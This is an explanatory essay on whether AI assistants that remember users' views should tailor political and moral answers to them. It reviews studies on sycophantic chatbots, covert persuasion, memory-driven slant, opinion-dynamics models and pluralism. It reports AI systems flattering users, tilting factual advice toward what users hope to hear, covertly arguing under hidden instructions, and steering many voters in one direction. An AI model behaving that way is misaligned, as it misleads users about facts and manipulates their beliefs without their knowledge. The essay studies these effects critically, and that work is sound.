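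The assistant in the experiment opposed its users' views. One that agrees with its user doesn't have to look for a chance to raise the subject, because Ana raises it herself. It is also less likely to arouse suspicion. People with the covert assistant rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, whereas Rathje's participants thought the agreeing chatbots were fair. Perceived bias matters for influence as well as for sales. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), found that people are harder to persuade when they see a model as politically biased.

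However, agreement can't win over someone who is already convinced, and even an assistant that always agrees can influence political views only when politics comes up. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of a week of US conversations with Claude in September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% on elections or voting. So neither the 1-point figure nor the 21-point figure is an estimate of the effect of agreement. The most useful lesson for Ana's case is that results from an arranged political discussion can greatly exaggerate the effect of weeks of ordinary use.

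### What transfers from personal advice

Some of the strongest evidence on agreeable chatbots comes from studies of quarrels between friends, partners and relatives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 preprint of the same name describes two methods. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the person asking about it was in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed that person or sided with the majority. In the other, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

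After a single interaction with a sycophantic model, people felt more in the right and were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. Iyer reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which is similar to leaving out the other side's arguments in politics.

The Decoder describes two attempts to weaken the effect. Making the reply neutral and machine-like instead of warm didn't significantly change how much people thought they were at fault or how willing they were to reconcile. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't weaken the effect either. This fits Rathje's finding that facts affected attitudes more than validation did.

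The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to politics. In a private quarrel, the assistant often has only the user's account, and the user may not get a second opinion. Ana, by contrast, hears about taxes from the news, her union and her relatives, including some she disagrees with. The outcomes also differ, because refusing to apologize to a friend is a decision about one relationship, unlike supporting a tax. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Cheng's experiments don't show what people would have done without any AI, because they compared sycophantic replies with replies that challenged the user.

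Two other studies followed people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. They did not test whether something similar happens in politics. If it does, an assistant could make Ana feel that arguing with Ben is more trouble than it is worth, even if it never changes her view of taxes.

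Akbulut and colleagues tested the effect of personalization by having 992 people talk daily for five days with a chatbot relationship adviser that used memory, a questionnaire profile or no personal information. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and saw it as more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalization significantly changed how quickly this happened.

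The researchers plausibly attribute these changes to repeated exposure, but every group used a chatbot, so the study can't rule out other causes, such as people becoming more comfortable with the daily survey. The groups did differ in some ways over the five days. After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less inclined to follow advice. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalize probably caused the difference. The questionnaire group caught up over the following sessions. The rate at which people shared personal details grew faster with the memory version than without personalization, and each detail gives a system more to match.

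### The trial that memory needs

None of the experiments above randomly switched an assistant's memory on or off for months and then measured political opinions. Velez's trial lasted eight weeks and covered politics, but it varied hidden instructions to disagree rather than memory. Many participants in all three groups had also brought over their preferences from another assistant. Akbulut's trial varied memory, but it lasted only five days and covered only relationships. In the experiments with agreeing chatbots, researchers told the model which side to take, while a real assistant may infer the user's side wrongly, or identify it correctly but barely use it in its answers.

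A better trial would let people ask whatever they like and would compare three versions of the same assistant: one with ordinary memory, one with memory that it can't use on contested questions, and one with no memory. It would measure people's positions on issues, how certain they are, how well they know the other side's arguments and how they feel about opponents. Researchers would also need to record the assistant's answers, with users' consent, to check whether any change in opinion followed a change in the substance of those answers.

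Such a trial would have to be large. The main estimate in Velez's experiment came from 2,566 people and had a standard error of 0.018 SD. An experiment that precise usually has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.05 SD, or 2.8 standard errors. In the Princeton audit, memory moved the slant of ChatGPT's answers by only 0.10 SD, and most users rarely discuss politics, so memory's average effect on opinions could well be smaller than 0.05 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.025 SD would take four times as many people, or about 10,000.

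## Estimating the effect on polarization and shared knowledge

Nobody has run a long trial of memory, so any estimate of its effect on a society has to combine smaller pieces of evidence. A simple model helps because effects can add up, cancel out or fade, and it is hard to guess which.

### A model of repeated answers

The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be a user's position on an issue such as a wealth tax, where 0 is neutral and views further from 0 are more extreme. Let a be the position that an answer supports. After each exchange, the user moves part of the way toward the answer:

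x_(t+1) = x_t + α(a_t − x_t)

Here t counts the exchanges, and α is the fraction of the distance that the user moves. Suppose α is 0.02 and the user has 50 exchanges about the tax, roughly one a week for a year.

| Answers the user gets | Each exchange multiplies x by | x after 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (a = 0) | 0.98 | 36% of its starting value |
| Mirrored (a = x) | 1 | 100% |
| 20% stronger than the user's view (a = 1.2x) | 1.004 | 122% |

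If Ana starts at −0.5 and Ben at +0.5, the gap between them is 1. Neutral answers would shrink it to 0.36, mirrored answers would leave it at 1, and stronger answers would widen it to 1.22.

Mirroring alone therefore preserves existing divisions, because it removes the moderating effect of neutral answers. Whether that counts as harm depends on the alternative, since the gap ends up almost three times as wide as with a balanced assistant but no wider than with no assistant. Ana and Ben would move further apart only if something amplified their views, such as answers more extreme than their own.

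Partial matching removes only part of the moderating effect. If each answer is halfway between neutral and the user's view, x still falls to 61%. The slant of ChatGPT's answers shifted by 0.10 SD, a much smaller move away from neutral.

### What the numbers depend on

The results depend heavily on α. If it is 0.002, neutral answers reduce x only to 90%, and stronger answers raise it only to 102%. The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much α can vary. The openly persuasive conversation moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale, so α was about 0.25 if the chatbot argued for a position two points from the typical user's. Eight weeks of covert argument moved people 0.05 points, over an average of two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. On the same assumption, α was only about 0.01 per conversation. α also varies between models. Chen and colleagues found Claude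 models the most persuasive of those they tested and Grok the least.

The model also assumes that people have no attachment to their original opinion. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard alternative described in *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), gives each person a fixed inner opinion that pulls them back. If that pull is as strong as the assistant's (0.02), neutral answers reduce x to 56% of its starting value after 50 exchanges, and the stronger answers raise it to 114%. With the stronger answers, x eventually levels off at 125% instead of growing forever.

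Another possibility is that people ignore views too far from their own. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) describes a model in which people move toward another view only if it lies within a set distance of theirs. If that distance were 0.4, Ana, at −0.5, would ignore neutral answers but still respond to slightly stronger versions of her own view. But Velez and colleagues found that the effect of covert argument did not vary with the strength of people's initial attitudes, which is some evidence against a sharp cutoff.

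Mirroring can do more harm when circumstances change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use the same kind of rule, but their assistant pulls the user toward its stored picture of her values, which it updates only gradually. The user also learns from her circumstances. If these change at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by a distance of

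(α + λ) / (λ × w) × v

where λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture and w is how fast the user learns. With the researchers' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she lags by 40v, compared with 20v if the assistant has no influence. If circumstances stay the same, the stored picture catches up with her and the pull disappears, as with mirrored answers.

Suppose a wealth tax passes and raises less than Ana expected. An assistant that remembers her views from last year could keep giving her the same arguments it gave her then, so she would adjust her views more slowly. But the model's settings are assumptions, and it treats one set of values as the best fit for each set of circumstances. That makes sense for learning how much a tax raised, but not for deciding whether it is fair.

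### Where amplification could come from

Feeds can amplify views because they select from what already exists. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) modeled a news site that tries to maximize clicks from a reader who prefers articles she agrees with, and found that personalization favored more extreme opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a version of this model in which the site has only two articles, one at each extreme, so the article a moderate reader agrees with more is always more extreme than her own view. An assistant can write an answer that matches Ana's position exactly, so it can please her without amplifying her views.

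Amplification could still occur when people use assistants to talk to each other. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' more conservative. The average change would have moved a median author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments that showed signs of AI writing tended to echo the post they replied to. This reinforced views when both authors were on the same side and softened disagreement when they were on opposite sides, but the reinforcement was stronger.

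The change occurred mostly among people who had commented less often, and their writing also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Hostility fell at the same time, even in comments that people seemed to have written themselves.

This is the closest thing to evidence of amplification across a whole community, but it measures posts rather than beliefs. Wang and colleagues scored slant by matching comments to phrases that members of Congress use. ChatGPT may write more like a politician than the average Reddit user, so using it could raise a user's score without changing their position. The researchers also had to infer which comments involved AI. Their before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes too, although their checks gave no sign that the 2022 midterms explained the result.

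### One assistant pulling everyone the same way

An assistant that ignores users' views could instead shift everyone in the same direction. Suppose it gives everyone answers at −0.2, slightly left of neutral. In the simple model, after 50 exchanges Ana has moved from −0.5 to about −0.31 and Ben from +0.5 to about +0.05. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.36, just as it would with neutral answers, but their average position has moved from 0 to −0.13. A researcher who measured only polarization would count the smaller gap as a success and miss the shift to the left.

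Social contact could increase the shift. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had language models polish people's posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edited posts still leaned in consistent directions, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modeled a network in which people read each other's edited posts, so that the AI acts like an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, the network multiplies the AI's initial bias by

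(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

where s is the weight people put on their original opinion and m is the share of a writer's opinion that survives the editing. With s = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the final shift in average opinion is 1.9 times the initial bias. With s = 0.1, it is 4.7 times.

In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users letting the AI edit every post, the shift reached 8.9 times the initial bias, the largest value across many settings. Few people let AI edit everything they post, but the result shows why a bias too small to notice in one post could still matter.

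A company can also introduce such a bias with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature and had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the stance of pro-life posts considerably more often than that of pro-choice posts. When the researchers removed a guideline about challenging mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

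Assistants can tailor their advice to each user and still steer large groups toward the same choice. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election. Changing a profile's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, yet all five models steered left-leaning profiles to the Communist Party. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall points to the models' sources, since news organizations increasingly block AI companies from collecting their articles while some campaign websites remain fully open.

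Homogenization can also mean that fewer people take a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who let the AI do much of the writing than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30% would become about 51%.

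The study randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. About 27 people used it heavily, and they may have cared less about the question to begin with. They also said their essays sounded less like them, so the essays' neutrality probably reflects the AI's writing more than a change in the participants' views.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, in which three models edited 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. Each model's edits generally shifted the essays toward support for the cars. In one case, the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, but the model reversed the student's claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks.

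AI writing suggestions may also nudge people's views, even when people ignore them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports this finding from a March 2026 study in *Science Advances*. If the finding holds, an assistant could influence Ana's views while she writes her flyer, without answering a question about taxes.

### Facts that people no longer share

The opinion model does not include knowledge. Tailored errors could leave Ana and Ben disagreeing about how much the last tax rise brought in, even as they move closer together on the tax rate. If an assistant gave everyone the same error, the two could agree on a figure that is wrong.

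Luettgau and colleagues' study suggests that chatbots don't make people less informed on average, but persuasive answers are more worrying. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes research that checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots. Arguments with many factual claims were the most persuasive, but the more information they contained, the less accurate they tended to be.

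Overconfidence is a separate problem, because even accurate facts can make a case look stronger than it is if they are one-sided. In the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, chatbots that agreed with people raised users' certainty by about 4 points out of 100.

People are less likely to catch such problems if they can't see each other's answers. In a 2021 article about targeted online advertising, Silvia Milano and colleagues called this "epistemic fragmentation". Because each person sees different advertisements in private, someone who gets a misleading one can't tell whether it is part of a pattern and can't easily join others in complaining. Regulators and platforms then have to find the harm.

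Suppose a newspaper prints a wrong figure for tax revenue, 100,000 people read it, and 1 reader in 1,000 knows the subject well enough to notice. About 100 people can complain, and a printed correction reaches everyone else. If an assistant gives the same wrong figure in 100,000 private chats, about 100 users still notice, but each of them corrects only their own chat. Tailoring makes this worse if the errors favor the user's side, because users are less likely to question a figure that helps their case, and the people on the other side who would question it never see it.

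The comparison with advertising has limits. Ana can easily send her answer to Ben, and the company can examine answers across many accounts. Outside researchers can find an error that appears for everyone by asking the question themselves, but an error that depends on the assistant's memory of one user is much harder for them to find.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers helps show how to repair the damage. In a 2020 article, he describes an epistemic bubble as a setting where relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. He defines an echo chamber as a setting where members have also learned to distrust outside voices. Hearing the missing argument can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members expected outsiders to say such things and have a reason ready for dismissing them.

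If an assistant leaves out the investment argument, it puts Ana in a bubble, and adding a paragraph could fix that. If it tells her that economists who oppose wealth taxes are working for the rich, it helps build an echo chamber. The political audits found mostly omissions and changes of emphasis, so there is more evidence for bubbles than for echo chambers. But Ana could also come to see her own assistant as neutral and everyone else's as biased, and then a balanced answer from Ben's assistant would not persuade her.

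### Advice from an AI that wants to please

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use economic theory to study how a wish to please can distort factual advice. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, their model assumes that:

- the AI knows more than the user about a fact that matters to her, such as how much a tax would raise
- the AI's goals include both accuracy and how well off the user feels
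- the user has political preferences, which make some facts more welcome than others, and prior beliefs about what the facts are

The AI therefore tilts its advice toward what the user wants to believe. Users who underestimate the AI's incentive to do this mistake the tilted advice for unbiased information. If Ana hopes the tax would raise a lot and Ben hopes it wouldn't, their beliefs about the revenue can move apart even though both consulted a well-informed adviser.

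Sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. Suppose the assistant tells Ana that the evidence is "encouraging" both when it is strong and when it is mixed. She can discount the word, but she can't tell which kind of evidence the assistant saw. Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication can make the AI's messages worse, although it helps users interpret them. Better-informed users get more informative advice with less tilt.

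Their most surprising result is that the distortion matters most when a user's preferences and prior beliefs diverge. Someone who wants a wealth tax and already expects it to raise plenty of money needs little reassurance, but someone who wants the tax and suspects it would raise little is more likely to be told what she hopes to hear. That reassurance could change her belief about how much the tax would raise.

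The result depends on whether assistants behave as if they cared how users feel about the facts. Training on approval encourages this, but developers also train assistants to be accurate, and the theory doesn't establish which influence is stronger in any real product. Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can test this by varying a user's stated preferences and beliefs separately and seeing how the advice changes. Most audits vary only the user's political side, so they would not distinguish the effect of preferences from that of beliefs.

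### How large each effect probably is

For a rough estimate, we combine the main measurements and assume that a user discusses politics once a week and that an answer's effect is proportional to its slant.

- On the seven-point scale in the Princeton audit, a fully one-sided answer is 3 points from neutral. Memory moved answers about 0.08 points toward the user's side, or roughly 3% of that distance.
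- In the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, one conversation with an agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.7 points out of 100 more extreme. Three percent of that is 0.08 points.
- In the side experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the effect disappeared within three weeks. The total therefore stops growing when the gain from three conversations (0.24 points) equals 40% of what has built up, which happens at 0.6 points.

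If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.6 points is about 0.02 SD. For someone who gets fully one-sided answers every week, the same calculation gives 20 points. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard. In the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, the effect of covert argument did not clearly grow over time.

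Feelings toward the other side need to be estimated separately from opinions, because the two don't always change together. On Reddit, positions moved apart while hostility fell. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), conversations with an AI that defied people's expectations of partisans reduced affective polarization without changing attitudes on the issues. The feed experiments also give little reason to expect polite agreement to increase dislike.

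The table combines these results with the rest of the evidence. The sizes are judgments, not measurements.

| Outcome | Likely size | Confidence | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue polarization | About 0.02 SD for a weekly political user; perhaps several points out of 100 for frequent users who get one-sided answers | Moderate that the average is small; low for frequent users | People who often argue about politics with an assistant and make their side clear |
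| Affective polarization | Close to zero, in either direction | Low to moderate | People whose assistant repeats their contempt for opponents |
| Overconfidence | About 1 point out of 100 for a weekly political user | Low | People who get facts for only one side and don't check them elsewhere |
| Knowledge of facts | About the same gain as from a web search; view-matching may reduce it | Moderate for the gain, low for the reduction | People who hope for one answer but suspect another |
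| Opinions becoming more alike | Small in each answer, but in the same direction for many users | Moderate for what people write, low for what they believe | People without firm views, and people who let AI write for them |
| Errors that go unnoticed | Nobody has measured this | Very low | People who use memory and rarely compare answers with others |

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly forecasts that AI will reinforce existing habits more than transform them, partly because most people will continue to follow little political news. The estimates would need to rise if people began discussing politics with assistants much more often, or if memory came to affect answers as strongly as an hour of argument does now.

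If voters shift in opposite directions, the changes roughly cancel out in the vote count, but a small shift in the same direction could decide a close election.

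## Arguments for and against matching a user's values

Evidence about average effects can't settle whether assistants should match users' values. People may be entitled to advice that fits their values even if society gains nothing from it. An assistant may also wrong a user by hiding opposing arguments, even ones that would never have changed the user's mind.

### Why a single default can be unfair

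An assistant that ignores its users' values still reflects the values of the people who chose which answers to reward in training. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people. Their example is WebGPT, an early system that described mainly Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A user in Jaipur would have had to ask specifically about Indian weddings.

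Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects to averaging people's preferences at all. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a model trained on the pooled ratings will be direct with everyone. She compares this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She acknowledges that the theorem doesn't formally apply to reward models, but argues that there too, every way of combining different people's preferences involves a value judgment.

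*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of real populations, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after training, where 0 means an identical spread of answers. By comparison, the distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was 0.26. A model that always gave the most popular answer would also score badly, so the result shows a loss of variety but doesn't show that the makers' own opinions took over. The models tested are also now old.

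The other main argument for tailoring is that refusing to adapt can be paternalistic. If a client won't invest in weapons, a good financial adviser doesn't reopen the question at every meeting. An assistant that kept raising it would treat the client as someone who hadn't thought about it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1997) treats the ideal of critically examining one's deepest aims as part of one way of life, which some religious citizens may reject. A developer that made a believer face objections to her faith for the sake of her intellectual independence would be imposing a value she may not share.

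Gârbacea also calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That is plausible for features like technical depth and formality, which most of her examples concern. It isn't true of Ana's tax question, because Ben has to live under any law she helps to pass. Gârbacea's own framework allows personalization on value-laden topics only with transparency, user control and protection against reinforcing harmful patterns, and it keeps factual accuracy the same for everyone. But it treats emphasis, like tone, as safe to adapt, and the Princeton audit found most of the slant in emphasis.

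### Benefits that come with risks

Kirk and colleagues pair the benefits of personalization with its risks because the same feature often produces both. Four of these pairs matter most for political and moral answers. The examples are invented.

| Benefit | Paired risk | How both could happen to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for values | Bias reinforcement | The assistant takes her belief in equality as a starting point, then stops mentioning evidence that is awkward for it |
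| User autonomy | Profiling without consent | She tells it one political view, and it infers the rest from her union work |
| Usefulness | Dependency | Its advice on local ballot measures is so convenient that she stops reading about them elsewhere |
| Diversity and representation | Polarization | It serves union members and business owners equally well, but the two groups no longer hear the same arguments |

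Kirk and colleagues don't rank these by likelihood or severity, so readers can't tell from the list whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but it does help them locate the problem. In the first row, the assistant can respect Ana's belief in equality without leaving out the awkward evidence. Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that a model can adapt to a user's culture and still present several viewpoints.

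### Why people need to hear the other side

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument against one-sided answers: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Someone who can't answer the opposing arguments, or doesn't know what they are, has no grounds for preferring their own opinion. Mill adds that people should hear these arguments in their most persuasive form from those who believe them, not just from their own teachers.

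Few balanced answers meet that standard. Ana can read a sentence that begins "Critics worry that" and learn that an objection exists without feeling its force. Mill would probably have seen some promise in a better assistant, though. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for the Socratic dialogues that would make a question's difficulties as vivid as a determined opponent would. His case for hearing opponents doesn't require false balance about settled facts, because he exempted subjects like mathematics, where all the arguments are on one side.

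Mill's argument is weaker against a tailored answer than against censorship, because Ana can still look up the opposing case. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that his harm principle, which lets society restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, could permit personalization that hurts nobody else. Mill's views therefore support letting Ana choose a one-sided assistant, but they also give her good reasons not to.

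Rawls argues that on fundamental political questions, people owe each other reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. This is because laws coerce everyone, including those who reject the religion or philosophy behind them. He calls this requirement the "criterion of reciprocity" and calls reasoning that meets it "public reason".

This doesn't rule out tailoring. Rawls applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates, and he exempts civil society and "media of any kind". A private conversation with an assistant is much closer to the exempt cases. But he also asks citizens to judge fundamental questions as if they were legislators, and he warns that democracy can't make sound decisions without an informed public. Ana can't offer Ben reasons he could accept if her assistant never tells her what concerns him.

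### Consent and stereotypes

If Ana chose a socialist assistant for herself, she could allow for its slant, but she can't consent to a slant she doesn't notice. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Disclosing the slant helps but isn't a complete remedy. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when people knew about the bias.

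Gârbacea concedes that satisfying people's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to revise those preferences, and the ability to revise them is part of autonomy. She replies that a system can also learn what people want on reflection, such as not being trapped in a filter bubble. That reply holds only if developers train the system on more than momentary choices.

Inferred politics raises the further problem of stereotyping. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 73% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans called abortion morally acceptable. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a user is a Democrat and thinks she is otherwise a Republican. The chance that she finds abortion acceptable is then

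0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.62

An answer matched to the typical Democrat's view would therefore misjudge almost four in ten such users. Even if the assistant knew a user's party for certain, it would be wrong about her view 27% of the time. A user who is misjudged gets neither a balanced answer nor advice that fits her own values.

### Three kinds of pluralism

People who want assistants to respect diverse values can mean different things. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, each of which supports a different argument.

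| Kind | What the model does | Response to "Should taxes on the wealthy go up?" | Argument it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | The main cases for and against | People need to hear opposing reasons |
| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully reflects a given perspective | A libertarian's answer, if the user asks for one | People are entitled to advice that fits their commitments |
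| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | "Yes" in 60% of replies, if 60% of the population would say yes | One default should not erase minority views |

The first kind, Overton pluralism, takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Deciding which answers count as reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues include any answer with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and any answer that large parts of the population agree with. The second test could include a popular falsehood. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. For a factual question, support should mean the strength of the evidence for an answer, not the number of people who believe it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large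 Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model for Overton pluralism, so a large system isn't necessary.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steerable pluralism requires an answer to be faithful to the perspective it adopts, not just different from other answers. A "libertarian" answer that no libertarian would recognize doesn't qualify. However, the definition doesn't specify who supplies the perspective. The model uses the same ability whether Ana asks for a socialist's view or a memory file supplies the label "socialist" without her knowledge. The case for tailoring is much stronger in the first situation, where Ana is steering the model.

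Distributional pluralism can be written as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who would give it. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes for strange advice. In the Gallup poll, 49% of Americans called abortion morally acceptable, 41% called it morally wrong and 8% said it depends. A model that matched those figures would tell about half of its users that abortion is acceptable and most of the rest that it is wrong, with chance deciding who heard which. Developers would also have to choose the group, and a product with users all over the world has no obvious one.

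### Reasoning within a user's values

An assistant can help someone reason from her own values without endorsing them itself. Rawls uses the term "conjecture" for a similar practice, arguing from what one takes to be another person's beliefs without sharing them. His purpose was narrower, to show people that their own doctrines allow them to support a fair democratic system. But he also required the speaker to be sincere and to say openly that the premises are not his own, and both conditions suit an assistant well.

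The difference shows in the wording of an answer:

| Question | Reasoning within stated values | Presenting those values as the answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Does IVF fit my Catholic faith? | "The Church teaches that IVF is wrong, even for a married couple." | "IVF is wrong." |
| I care most about low-paid workers. Does immigration lower wages? | "Here is the evidence on low-paid workers, including studies that disagree." | "Yes, immigration hurts workers." |
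| Is abortion wrong if life is sacred from conception? | "On that premise, it is very hard to justify. Many people reject the premise, for these reasons." | "Abortion is wrong." |

The answers in the middle column have the form "if these premises hold, this follows" or attribute a view to someone. A person who rejects the premises or the view can still confirm that the answer is correct. For example, Ben can check what the Church teaches about IVF without being Catholic.

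### A Catholic asking about IVF

This user raised her faith herself, and much of what she needs is factual. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, as published by the US bishops' conference, calls fertilization techniques that involve only a married couple "perhaps less reprehensible" than those using donors or surrogates, but still "morally unacceptable". The Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) objects to IVF mainly because it separates conception from sex between spouses and often involves destroying embryos. The document permits treatments that help sex lead to conception, including hormones, surgery for endometriosis and the repair of blocked fallopian tubes. These options may matter more to her than the Church's position on IVF.

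If a Catholic user asks whether IVF fits her faith, matching the answer to what most Catholics think would mislead her. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) found that about 8 in 10 US Catholics said the Church should allow IVF. Catholic Review reports that the share was 71% even among those who attend Mass weekly. An assistant that relied on these figures might tell her that IVF fits her faith, which misstates the Church's teaching. One that assumed she accepts the teaching could easily misjudge her. An assistant can avoid both mistakes by explaining the teaching, mentioning that many Catholics disagree with it, and leaving the decision to her.

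Some Catholics seem to want to know the Church's position on IVF. Catholic News Agency describes a 2025 poll of 1,000 Catholic voters in which opinion moved 14 points against IVF after the pollsters explained that position. The poll's sponsor, EWTN News, is a Catholic outlet with a stake in the result, and people who have just heard their Church's view may feel pressure to agree. The shift still suggests that the teaching was new or newly persuasive to some respondents.

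Suppose instead that the user never mentioned her faith. She asks about IVF success rates, and the assistant remembers only that she sings in a parish choir. It should give her the success rates without adding an account of Catholic doctrine, which would rest on a guess about her beliefs and could feel like a rebuke.

### A voter asking about immigration and wages

This question is mainly about evidence, though it sounds political. The answer depends on whose wages the voter means, over what period, and compared with what. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the question may have several reasonable answers, so an honest reply gives a range and explains why estimates differ.

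The voter's values can properly affect what the reply discusses first. If he cares most about low-paid workers, the assistant has a reason to start with them, but not to pick the studies that found the largest losses. A developer can check for biased selection by asking the same question for a second voter who cares most about welcoming newcomers. The order may differ, but both voters should get the same estimates for low-paid workers and the same account of the uncertainty.

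Values matter more if the user then asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. Two people can accept the same wage estimate but disagree about how to weigh wages against the interests of employers, consumers and migrants. An assistant that changes the estimate to suit each of them hides this disagreement, because each will think the other has the facts wrong.

### A person asking whether abortion is wrong

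When a user asks whether abortion is wrong, the dispute is about the premises themselves, such as the moral status of a fetus and what a woman may refuse to do with her body. If the user states no premises, the assistant has no values to reason from, so it should present the strongest case for each main position and explain where they disagree. If memory records that she is Catholic, a plain "yes" would base a moral verdict on an inference about her. It would be better to ask whether she wants to explore the question from within her faith.

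Even when users state their values, those values often leave the conclusion open. On abortion, someone who says that compassion matters most could apply it first to the woman, to the fetus, or to both. An assistant that tells this user what "your values" imply has chosen one interpretation for them, and they may find it harder to dispute because it seems to come from their own beliefs.

The right approach also depends on whether the user is making a personal decision or a political one. Rawls observes that Catholics may accept a right to abortion as legitimate law while continuing to argue against it and never using it themselves. An assistant could help a Catholic user think through her own pregnancy in terms of her faith. If she then wants to write to a legislator, the assistant could help her find reasons that people outside her Church might accept.

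### Whether neutrality is possible

Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may object that a balanced answer already concedes too much, since few people want both sides of the case for killing children. Fisher and colleagues agree that true neutrality is impossible, and they give several reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
- The center is a political position too, so splitting the difference doesn't escape politics.
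- Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because consequences are hard to predict and intentions are hard to see.
- Training data and human ratings carry biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still slant a particular answer by chance.

Their reply draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present the range of reasonable views or label its own bias. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's bias or disclose its general leanings. Society can also rely on a variety of systems with different biases.

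Mirroring users' views is the opposite of treating users alike, and it is a poor candidate for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues compare mirroring to a therapist repeating a patient's thought without judging it. But an assistant that mirrors a user also gives her new arguments for her side, which the therapist doesn't do. Fisher and colleagues also rate mirroring as weak on fairness and safety, and treating users alike as weak only on user agency. The slant in every default is therefore not a good argument for slanting answers toward each user's views.

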